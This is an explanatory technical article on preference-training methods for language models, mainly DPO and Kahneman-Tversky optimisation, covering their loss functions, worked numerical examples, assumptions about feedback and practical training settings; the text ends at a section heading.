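# KTO and distributionally robust optimisation as alternatives to direct preference optimisation

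## What does direct preference optimisation assume about human feedback?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses, and a rater's choice between them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO merges these two stages into one loss function, a quantity that training minimises.

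DPO is still in regular use. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, lists it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a usual part of post-training. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small new model, describes a short DPO run before reinforcement learning.

Several later methods keep much of DPO's design but change what it requires of the feedback. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single responses marked good or bad. Distributionally robust optimisation still uses preference pairs but guards against wrong labels and unrepresentative data. Other methods assign credit to individual steps or tokens within a response. Each is easiest to understand as a change to the DPO loss.

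### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. They then continue the same next-token training on a smaller collection of prompts with suitable responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Somebody has to write or select those responses. Saying which of two responses is better is often easier, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, and this is the practical reason for collecting preferences.

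In the standard procedure, the fine-tuned model produces two responses to a prompt $x$, and a rater chooses between them. Each record contains the prompt, the chosen response $y_w$ ("winner") and the rejected response $y_l$ ("loser"). In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) allow the rater to be a human or a strong language model. Some pairs involve no rater. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the training data of the open model OLMo 3 include 125,000 pairs in which the chosen response comes from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family.

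To learn from such pairs, developers need a rule that connects choices to quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

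If two responses have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. The model therefore allows for disagreement, mostly about responses with similar rewards. Because the probability depends only on the difference in rewards, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

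### The KL penalty

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the pairs under the Bradley-Terry rule. They then train the policy, which is the language model under training, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the reference model's. It equals the average of the log-ratio $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the policy's own responses. The coefficient beta sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

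The penalty is useful because a reward model is accurate only for the sort of responses it was trained on, and a policy that moves far from them can get unreliable high scores. Rafailov and colleagues add that without the penalty, the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) mention in *KTO* that maximising reward alone may stop the model from writing grammatically.

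Developers usually maximise this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy must generate new responses throughout training for the reward model to score, which makes the process slow and often unstable.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO avoids the reinforcement learning because the objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt and divide the objective by $-\beta$. Maximising it then becomes the same task as

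$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution. Multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r(x, y)/\beta)$ and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

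The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is the partition function. The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

On its own this formula is of little use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly give. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

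$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A reward is thus a scaled log-ratio plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. Now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write $h_\theta(x, y)$ for its log-ratio, $\log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. Maximising the probability of the raters' actual choices then gives the DPO loss:

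$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Training needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to responses already in the dataset. The scaled log-ratio, usually called the implicit reward, replaces the separate reward model. In principle this loses nothing, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, to the scaled log-ratio of some policy. The proof allows the policy to be any distribution, but a network with a limited number of parameters cannot represent every distribution.

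### A worked example

Suppose that beta is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, and that after some training the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −1. The policy now gives the chosen response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected response about 0.37 times. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the scaled margin is 0.3. The logistic function converts this margin to a preference probability of about 0.574, and the loss for the pair is $-\log 0.574$, or about 0.554. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. At this beta, a preference probability of 0.9 would require the log-ratios to differ by about 22, compared with 3 in this example.

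The gradient of the loss shows what one training step does. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A gradient descent step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response, with the same coefficient on each. The factor $\sigma(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w))$ sets the size of the step. In the example it is $\sigma(-0.3)$, about 0.426. Had the rater picked the other response, the margin would be −0.3 and the factor about 0.574. DPO thus gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks against the label. When Rafailov and colleagues raised one log-probability and lowered the other without this weighting,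 the model wrote summaries that repeated a single word over and over.

The two pushes act on the same parameters, however, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −4 and −7 give the same loss as +2 and −1, but in the first case the chosen response is about 55 times less likely than it was under the reference model. Such drops do occur in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and trace it to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model. They trained the small model OLMo-1B on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its worst, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its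 refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this drop.

Pipano and colleagues give another reason for the effect. The same DPO loss also follows from a weaker penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any in it, the best policy under this penalty gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability.

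A low loss also doesn't mean that the chosen response is now more likely than the rejected one. If the reference model makes the rejected response 148 times as likely as the chosen one, the gap of 3 in the example only reduces that ratio to about 7.4. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude from cases like this that the two methods are equivalent only when the reference model is good enough, which seems too strong. Their own formula for the RLHF optimum also leaves the rejected response ahead in these cases, and the derivation above doesn't require the chosen response to be ahead, so the weakness lies in the KL-penalised objective that DPO and RLHF share.

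### Assumptions about the feedback

DPO assumes that feedback comes in pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe such data as relatively scarce and expensive. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, observe that paid raters generally make the comparisons, whereas ordinary users can leave a thumbs up or thumbs down in far greater numbers. They also expect comparisons to become harder as models improve, because both responses will be strong. DPO subtracts one response's reward from the other's, which cancels the term $\beta \log Z(x)$. With a single response the term remains, so a method for unpaired feedback has to handle it. KTO subtracts an estimated baseline, and the method of Richemond and colleagues learns the term.

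The loss also treats the labels as reliable. The Bradley-Terry model allows raters to differ, but it assumes that they are less likely to choose the worse response as the difference in reward grows. Errors from carelessness or misread instructions may not follow this pattern. In Rafailov and colleagues' study of summaries, human raters agreed 65% of the time when comparing DPO's output with PPO's best, which were fairly evenly matched, and 87% of the time when one side was clearly worse, roughly as Bradley-Terry predicts. For *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students labelled 300 pairs and agreed on nearly 80%.

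*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more troubling result. Ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days and made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 cases. Differences in taste between people cannot explain the reversals. The sample is small, though, and slight preferences were especially unstable, so near-ties account for some of them. Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish wrong labels from close calls. DPO does not distinguish them either, and it gives the larger weight, 0.574 in the example, to a wrong label on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly.

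Direct preference optimisation also assumes that one reward function fits all raters. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must then sum to zero. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, they must choose A over C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, no reward function reproduces the data, even though everyone would agree on the order. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model cannot repair the mismatch. Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, violate the condition more severely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes them to different qualities of the responses standing out in different comparisons.

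Pooling people with different tastes breaks the condition as well. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of raters who each follow the Bradley-Terry model need not follow it as a group. With enough data, DPO's implicit reward then ranks responses by Borda count, that is, by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. Their example concerns summaries for three equally large groups:

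| Summary | Reward, group A | Reward, group B | Reward, group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward. Yet DPO ranks it first because it beats each of the others in about 50.3% of comparisons. Two groups slightly prefer it every time, and the third group's strong dislike still counts as one vote. Whether to maximise average reward is a question of values, and a defender of majority choice might accept DPO's ranking. It is harder to defend the ranking's dependence on which alternatives the raters happened to see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% of the sample reverses the order of the other two.

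DPO therefore assumes that the training data resemble the conditions of use. Its loss is a plain average over the collected pairs, so common kinds of pair dominate and absent kinds have no effect. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that the balance of pairs can matter even with unlimited, correctly labelled data. They consider three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter. Changing that parameter to make the first response more likely makes the second less likely. If most pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO makes the first more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely, so the average reward falls below its starting point. A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, but real networks also have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

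When DPO appeared, there was little direct evidence of how it performed under changed conditions. Rafailov and colleagues trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, using GPT-4 to compare each output with a reference summary. At the best setting for each method, DPO won 36% of the comparisons and PPO 26%, against about 61% and 57% on Reddit posts. This suggests that DPO handles the change to news articles no worse than PPO. The test cannot show how much either method's performance declined, because the reference summaries changed along with the articles.

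Finally, DPO assumes that one judgement is enough for a whole response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single label pushes every token in the same direction with the same coefficient. If a rejected solution has nine correct steps and one mistake, DPO pushes down the probability of all ten.

Two alternatives to DPO share the abbreviation DRO. Distributionally robust optimisation, the older idea, minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the observed one, and it addresses unreliable labels and changed conditions. Direct reward optimisation, from Richemond and colleagues, is a method for single scored responses and the closest rival of KTO. From here on, DRO means only distributionally robust optimisation, and direct reward optimisation keeps its full name except in its main algorithm, DRO-V.

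## How does KTO learn from single responses marked good or bad?

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on responses that are rated individually, for example with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Each record contains a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a label, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call desirable or undesirable. KTO subtracts a reference point $z_0$ from the response's log-ratio, where DPO would subtract the log-ratio of a second response. This reference point estimates the log-ratio that a typical response from the current policy would have.

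### The loss term by term

The calculation starts from the same log-ratio as DPO, $h_\theta(x, y)$, and subtracts the reference point from it. If the result is positive, the response counts as a gain. If it is negative, the response counts as a loss in the everyday sense of the word. KTO then converts this gain or loss to a value:

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x, y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - h_\theta(x, y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

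Ethayarajh and colleagues call $v$ a human value function because they adapted it from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain gains and losses. The original curve raises each gain or loss to a power, which makes optimisation numerically unstable. They replaced it with the logistic function, which is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides. For a bad response, the two terms inside the brackets swap, so the value rises as the policy makes the response less likely.

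The loss is the average shortfall from the maximum value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\big[\lambda_y - v(x, y)\big]$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a good response and $\lambda_U$ for a bad one. Subtracting from $\lambda_y$ only keeps the loss from going below zero and does not affect training. Because $1 - \sigma(-t) = \sigma(t)$, the loss also has a shorter form, which *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) uses to summarise KTO. With $s = \sigma(\beta\,[h_\theta(x, y) - z_0])$, the loss is $\lambda_D(1 - s)$ for a good response and $\lambda_U s$ for a bad one.

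One can read $s$ as the probability, according to the policy, that the response is good. With both weights at 1, the KTO loss for one example is the probability of the wrong label, so it can never exceed 1. DPO uses the negative logarithm of the probability of the right choice, which grows without limit as the policy's ranking moves further from the rater's.

Beta sets how quickly the curve flattens. At a beta of 0.1, $s$ reaches 0.73 when the log-ratio is 10 above the reference point and 0.88 when it is 20 above. At a beta of 0.5, $s$ reaches the same values at 2 and 4 above. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave the log-ratio unscaled and put beta in the human value function. They find that beta still limits drift from the reference model much as it does in DPO.

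### Why the reference point is a KL divergence

In DPO, the baseline for a chosen response is the single rejected response in the same pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume instead that people judge a response against everything the model might have answered. The baseline is then the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses to the prompt, and this average is by definition a KL divergence:

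$$z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[h_\theta(x, y')\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

In RLHF the same quantity is a penalty on drift. In KTO it marks the level that a good response has to exceed.

In principle this choice also removes the partition function, as DPO's subtraction does. For the best policy $\pi^*$, the formula behind DPO gives a log-ratio of $r(x, y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. Averaging it over the responses of $\pi^*$ gives a KL divergence of $\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}[r(x, y')]/\beta - \log Z(x)$. Subtracting the second expression from the first and multiplying by beta leaves

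$$\beta\,\big[h^*(x, y) - z_0\big] = r(x, y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[r(x, y')\big]$$

The right-hand side is a response's reward minus the average reward of the policy's responses to that prompt. The cancellation needs an exact $z_0$ for every prompt, but in practice KTO uses one rough estimate for a whole group of prompts.

### Estimating the reference point

An exact $z_0$ would require the policy to generate many responses to every prompt throughout training, the slow step that makes RLHF expensive. Ethayarajh and colleagues use responses that are already in the dataset. Training handles examples in small groups called microbatches. Within a microbatch of $m$ examples, they shift the responses by one place, so that prompt 1 goes with response 2, prompt 2 with response 3, and the last prompt with response 1. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative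 average with zero:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_\theta(x_i, y_j)\right), \qquad j = (i \bmod m) + 1$$

Suppose the mismatched pairs in a microbatch of four have log-ratios of 3, −1, 2 and 0. Their average is 1, so all four examples share a reference point of 1. If the log-ratios were 1, −3, 0 and −2, the average would be −1 and the reference point would be set to 0.

Using the matched pairs would take less computation, since the loss needs their log-ratios anyway. But developers have often selected these responses as clear examples of good or bad answers, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect their log-ratios to be unusually high or low. Also, if the estimate came from a single matched pair with a positive log-ratio, subtracting it from that log-ratio would always leave zero, no matter how far the policy had moved. A microbatch of one has this problem because shifting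 its only response leaves it paired with its own prompt. Hugging Face's training library TRL therefore stops with an error if each device handles only one example at a time.

A KL divergence is never negative, but an estimate averaged over a few examples can be, so KTO sets negative estimates to zero, which is usually called clamping. Clamping makes the estimate less variable but biases it upward, because it raises estimates that are below zero and leaves overestimates unchanged.

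A more basic bias comes from the choice of responses. The average log-ratio equals the KL divergence only if the responses come from the policy. If they came from the reference model, the expected average would be $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive, so clamping would usually set the estimate to zero. Mismatched responses are answers to other prompts, so both models give them very low probabilities. Their log-ratios mostly reflect whether training has made similar text more or less likely, whatever the prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the policy may learn to give bad responses less probability after any prompt, which would make the estimate too low.

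They add that a person's baseline would also be biased, since people tend to overweight outputs they have judged recently. That is a reason to tolerate some bias, but not to expect the two biases to match.

If developers have just fine-tuned the model on the same good responses and use the result as the reference model, the estimate soon approaches zero, so they can save computation by setting $z_0$ to 0. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary in other cases. When they tested a model whose earlier fine-tuning had used a different dataset from the KTO stage, fixing $z_0$ at 0 lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

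KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant during each training step, so no gradient flows through it, which makes training more stable. If gradients flowed through $z_0$, every good example would also push down the probabilities of the mismatched responses in its microbatch, and every bad example would push them up. Neither change would be based on feedback, because nobody has judged those responses as answers to those prompts.

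### The worked example continued

The earlier example used a beta of 0.1 and log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. Here, the chosen response is marked good and the rejected one bad, both weights are 1, and the reference point is the value of 1 from the microbatch above.

The good response is 1 above the reference point. Its scaled value is 0.1, so $s = \sigma(0.1)$, about 0.525, and its loss is about 0.475. The bad response is 2 below the reference point. Its scaled value is −0.2, so $s$ and its loss are both about 0.450. Before training, all the log-ratios and the reference point were zero, and each loss was 0.5. The bad response's loss has therefore fallen further than the good one's, even though its log-ratio has moved only half as far from zero. With a reference point of 0, the two losses would be swapped. A good response with a log-ratio of 0.5 would count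 as a loss relative to the actual reference point, despite being more likely than it was under the reference model, because the mismatched responses rose by more on average.

DPO gives the same loss to log-ratios of −4 for the good response and −7 for the bad one as to +2 and −1, because the gap is 3 in both cases. KTO scores each response separately, but its total loss also barely changes between these two cases. With the reference point still at 1, lowering the good response from +2 to −4 raises its loss from 0.475 to about 0.622, while lowering the bad response from −1 to −7 cuts its loss from 0.450 to about 0.310. The total rises only from 0.925 to about 0.932. Near the reference point the logistic curve is almost straight, so the total depends almost entirely on the gap between the log-ratios, as it does in DPO. KTO penalises the drop in the good response more clearly once the log-ratios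 are far enough from the reference point for the curve to bend.

### How strongly each example pushes

The derivative of the logistic function is $\sigma(t)\,(1 - \sigma(t))$. Neither the reference model nor $z_0$ contributes a gradient, so the gradient of $h_\theta(x, y) - z_0$ is simply that of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The chain rule then gives, for one example,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x, y) = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,s(1 - s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

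with the minus sign for a good response and the plus sign for a bad one. A gradient descent step raises the probability of a good response and lowers that of a bad one. The factor $s(1 - s)$ sets the size of the push. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the log-ratio equals the reference point, and it falls towards zero on both sides. In the worked example it is about 0.249 for the good response and 0.248 for the bad one. DPO's corresponding factor was 0.426 for both.

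The difference matters most when the policy strongly contradicts a label. In the table below, the scaled value for a good response in KTO is $\beta\,[h_\theta(x, y) - z_0]$. For a bad response, the sign is reversed. For a pair in DPO, the scaled value is $\beta\,[h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l)]$. A negative value means that the policy contradicts the label.

| Scaled value | KTO weight, $s(1 - s)$ | DPO weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ |
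|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| +2 | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| +4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

At +4, both methods give the example very little weight. At −4, DPO gives it nearly the maximum weight, whereas KTO gives it about one fifty-fifth as much. For a scaled value $u$, KTO's weight is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, which is DPO's weight multiplied by the probability of the correct label. KTO therefore gives very little weight to examples that look badly wrong. This helps if the label is a mistake and hurts if the example is correct but difficult, and the gradient does not distinguish between the two cases.

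Before the first step all log-ratios are zero, so every response has a weight of 0.25, whether its label is right or wrong. KTO avoids learning a wrong label only if training on other examples moves the response's log-ratio far in the direction that contradicts that label. At a beta of 0.1, a scaled value of −4, which gives a weight of 0.018, requires a distance of 40 from the reference point. That is a large distance for a one-line answer, but a response of 400 tokens reaches it with an average difference of 0.1 per token, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Long responses can therefore lose their influence on training sooner than short ones. If the model learns too little as a result, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower beta and more passes over the data. Halving beta to 0.05 would raise the weight at the same distance from 0.018 to 0.105.

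Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the reference point forces the policy to learn what specifically makes a response good, because raising the response's probability in a blunt way also raises the KL divergence, and the loss does not improve. But $z_0$ has no gradient, so a rising KL divergence only changes the weights and does not itself push the policy back. For example, a good response with a log-ratio of 20 has a weight of 0.105 when $z_0$ is 0. If $z_0$ rises to 20, the weight returns to 0.25, and training keeps pushing the response up until it stands out from the baseline again. The same rise in $z_0$ lowers the weight of a bad response with a log-ratio of −20 from 0.105 to 0.018. The flattening of the curve, which beta controls, is what limits drift directly.

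### Turning pairs and ratings into labels

KTO can train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but most public datasets contain comparisons because the established methods require them. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore split each pair, marking the chosen response good and the rejected one bad, so that $n$ pairs become $2n$ examples. They call this labelling a naive assumption and expect a more careful conversion to work better.

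A preference pair shows only which response is better. Splitting it into separate good and bad examples therefore marks one response bad even if both are excellent, and one good even if both are poor. DPO also pushes the rejected response down, but its push fades once the chosen response's log-ratio is far enough above the rejected one's. In KTO, the push on a rejected response is strongest when its log-ratio is near the shared reference point, and it weakens as the log-ratio moves away in either direction. KTO can therefore keep pushing an excellent response down at nearly full strength, however well the policy already ranks the pair.

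Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran KTO with one randomly selected response per prompt, to imitate feedback that was never paired. This halved the data from UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset. It removed 72% of the training data from OpenAssistant, where prompts can have several responses.

Numerical ratings require a threshold, with responses above it labelled good and those below it labelled bad. Ratings far from the threshold can have a larger weight. On a five-point scale, a developer might drop the threes, label fours and fives good and ones and twos bad, and count the fives and ones double. With this threshold, if the model's answers to easy questions nearly always earn a four or five, those questions supply almost no bad examples, and the labels partly reflect how easy the question was.

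KTO can run on a single kind of label. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's implementation, mentions users who have succeeded with only good or only bad responses, and it advises a cautious learning rate when all of them are bad. With good responses alone and a beta of 0.01, Ethayarajh and colleagues obtained results close to those of supervised fine-tuning. This is because the scaled values stay near zero at such a low beta, so every step raises the log-probability of a good response with a nearly constant weight of about 0.25. Supervised fine-tuning also uses a constant weight.

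### Working settings

The inventors of KTO and the maintainers of TRL both offer advice, but they disagree on some points. In the table, $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. The effective batch size counts all the examples that contribute to one update, which may combine several microbatches.

| Setting | Ethayarajh and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Start at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Default $1 \times 10^{-6}$; stay between $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
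| Beta | 0.1 in most cases | Default 0.1 |
| Effective batch size | 8 to 128 | 16 to 128 |
| Examples processed together | At least 2 | At least 4; default 8 per device |
| $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.33 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, affects the result more than any other setting. They find that the best value for KTO is usually two to ten times the best value for DPO. For a model of 8 billion parameters, the default for DPO is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. They attribute the higher rate to KTO's rewards being smaller once the reference point is subtracted. KTO's smaller gradient weights are also consistent with a higher rate, but a constant difference in gradient size cannot be the whole explanation, because AdamW, the optimiser they recommend, divides each update by a running measure of the gradient's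 size and so cancels most of such a difference.

Hugging Face is more cautious. It advises against learning rates above $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for most models at a beta of 0.1, and recommends lower rates for lower betas. An example in an older version of its *TRL documentation* used $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Yet Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend $5 \times 10^{-6}$ with a beta of 0.05 for Llama-3 8B. In most of the paper's experiments, they kept DPO's default rate to make the methods comparable, so those results do not show how KTO performs at its recommended rate. For small datasets, Hugging Face suggests making more passes over the data rather than using a rate outside its recommended range.

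Given this disagreement, developers have to watch the training run. Hugging Face treats a growing margin between the implicit rewards of good and bad responses as a sign of improvement. But the margin can grow while both rewards fall, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say that too high a learning rate typically makes both fall. The average reward of the good responses, which TRL logs separately, is therefore more informative than the margin. Ideally it rises or stays level while the reward of the bad responses falls. A level reward is normal if the reference model has already had fine-tuning or preference training, because there is less left to improve.

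The best beta depends on the starting model. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.01 to 0.1 after fine-tuning on the same data and 0.1 to 0.5 if the reference model is already strong. For Llama-3 8B, they used 0.05 after fine-tuning and 0.1 without it. For the Instruct version, which had already gone through preference training, they used 0.25. A high beta suits a strong model because it limits how much training can undo. They also warn that the best beta for DPO may not suit KTO.

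Batch size matters more for KTO than for DPO because of the reference point. An average over two mismatched pairs is very noisy, and the noise affects the weight of every example in the group. Hugging Face points out that a large effective batch does not fix this if each step processes only a few examples, because the estimate uses only the examples processed together. Its 2025 trainer code reduces the noise by averaging over all devices before clamping the result.

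The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. If a dataset has 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones, and $\lambda_U$ is 1, Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule puts $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. They chose 13.33 for an experiment with this imbalance, which gives the good responses a total weight four-thirds that of the bad ones. This 4:3 ratio worked best on samples from three public datasets, whichever label was rarer, but 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. They say the slight tilt towards good responses helps because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalise bad ones. They suggest that a ratio below 1:1 may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

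Reweighting balances the total weight of good and bad examples but adds no information. At a $\lambda_D$ of 13.33, one response wrongly marked good carries about as much weight in training as 13 responses wrongly marked bad. Hugging Face's code warns when the weights do not suit the numbers of good and bad examples, and recommends changing only one of the weights.

### Memory cost and software

Standard KTO, like DPO, keeps both the policy and the reference model in memory. It also runs each mismatched response through both models, which takes extra time but relatively little memory because these responses need no gradient. A KTO batch is smaller than a DPO batch with the same number of records, because each DPO record contains two responses.

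Because TRL fixes the mismatched pairs before training, it can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance, so only the policy has to stay in memory during training. Fixing the pairs also means that TRL reads the examples in a fixed order by default, so developers should shuffle the data beforehand. They should also avoid placing two responses to the same prompt next to each other, since shifting the responses by one place would then pair the prompt with a genuine answer to it. The default maximum length is also worth checking, because TRL cuts off any text beyond 1,024 tokens, counting prompt and response together. If a response was marked bad for a mistake beyond that limit, training will penalise only text that comes before the mistake.

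Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested a version with no reference model. It assumes the reference model gives every response the same probability, so the quantity inside the logistic function becomes beta times the difference between the response's log-probability and the average log-probability of the policy's responses. Dropping the reference model saves memory, but accuracy on GSM8K was 47.5%, against 53.5% for standard KTO. This version was also more sensitive to the weights, and lost several points when $\lambda_D$ was 1.5 or 2 instead of 1.75.

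TRL offers one alternative to the standard loss, `apo_zero_unpaired`, which uses KTO's formula with $z_0$ fixed at 0 and so skips the KL estimate. Hugging Face recommends it when the good responses are better than what the model normally produces. Ethayarajh and colleagues would set $z_0$ to 0 in a narrower case, after fine-tuning on those same responses.

In 2026, Hugging Face moved KTO to a module for experimental features with version 1.0 of its TRL library. An earlier edition of Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* called its return to the stable part of the library a high priority, and it was back by version 1.11.0. Hugging Face's *TRL* lists it among the main trainers, with its own command. TRL accepts paired datasets and splits them automatically. In Hugging Face's example, training a model of half a billion parameters on a small mixed dataset takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors.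 For larger models, EleutherAI's *RLHF and RLAIF in GPT-NeoX* describes KTO support in GPT-NeoX, a library built for large-scale training.

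## Does KTO depend on its psychological theory?

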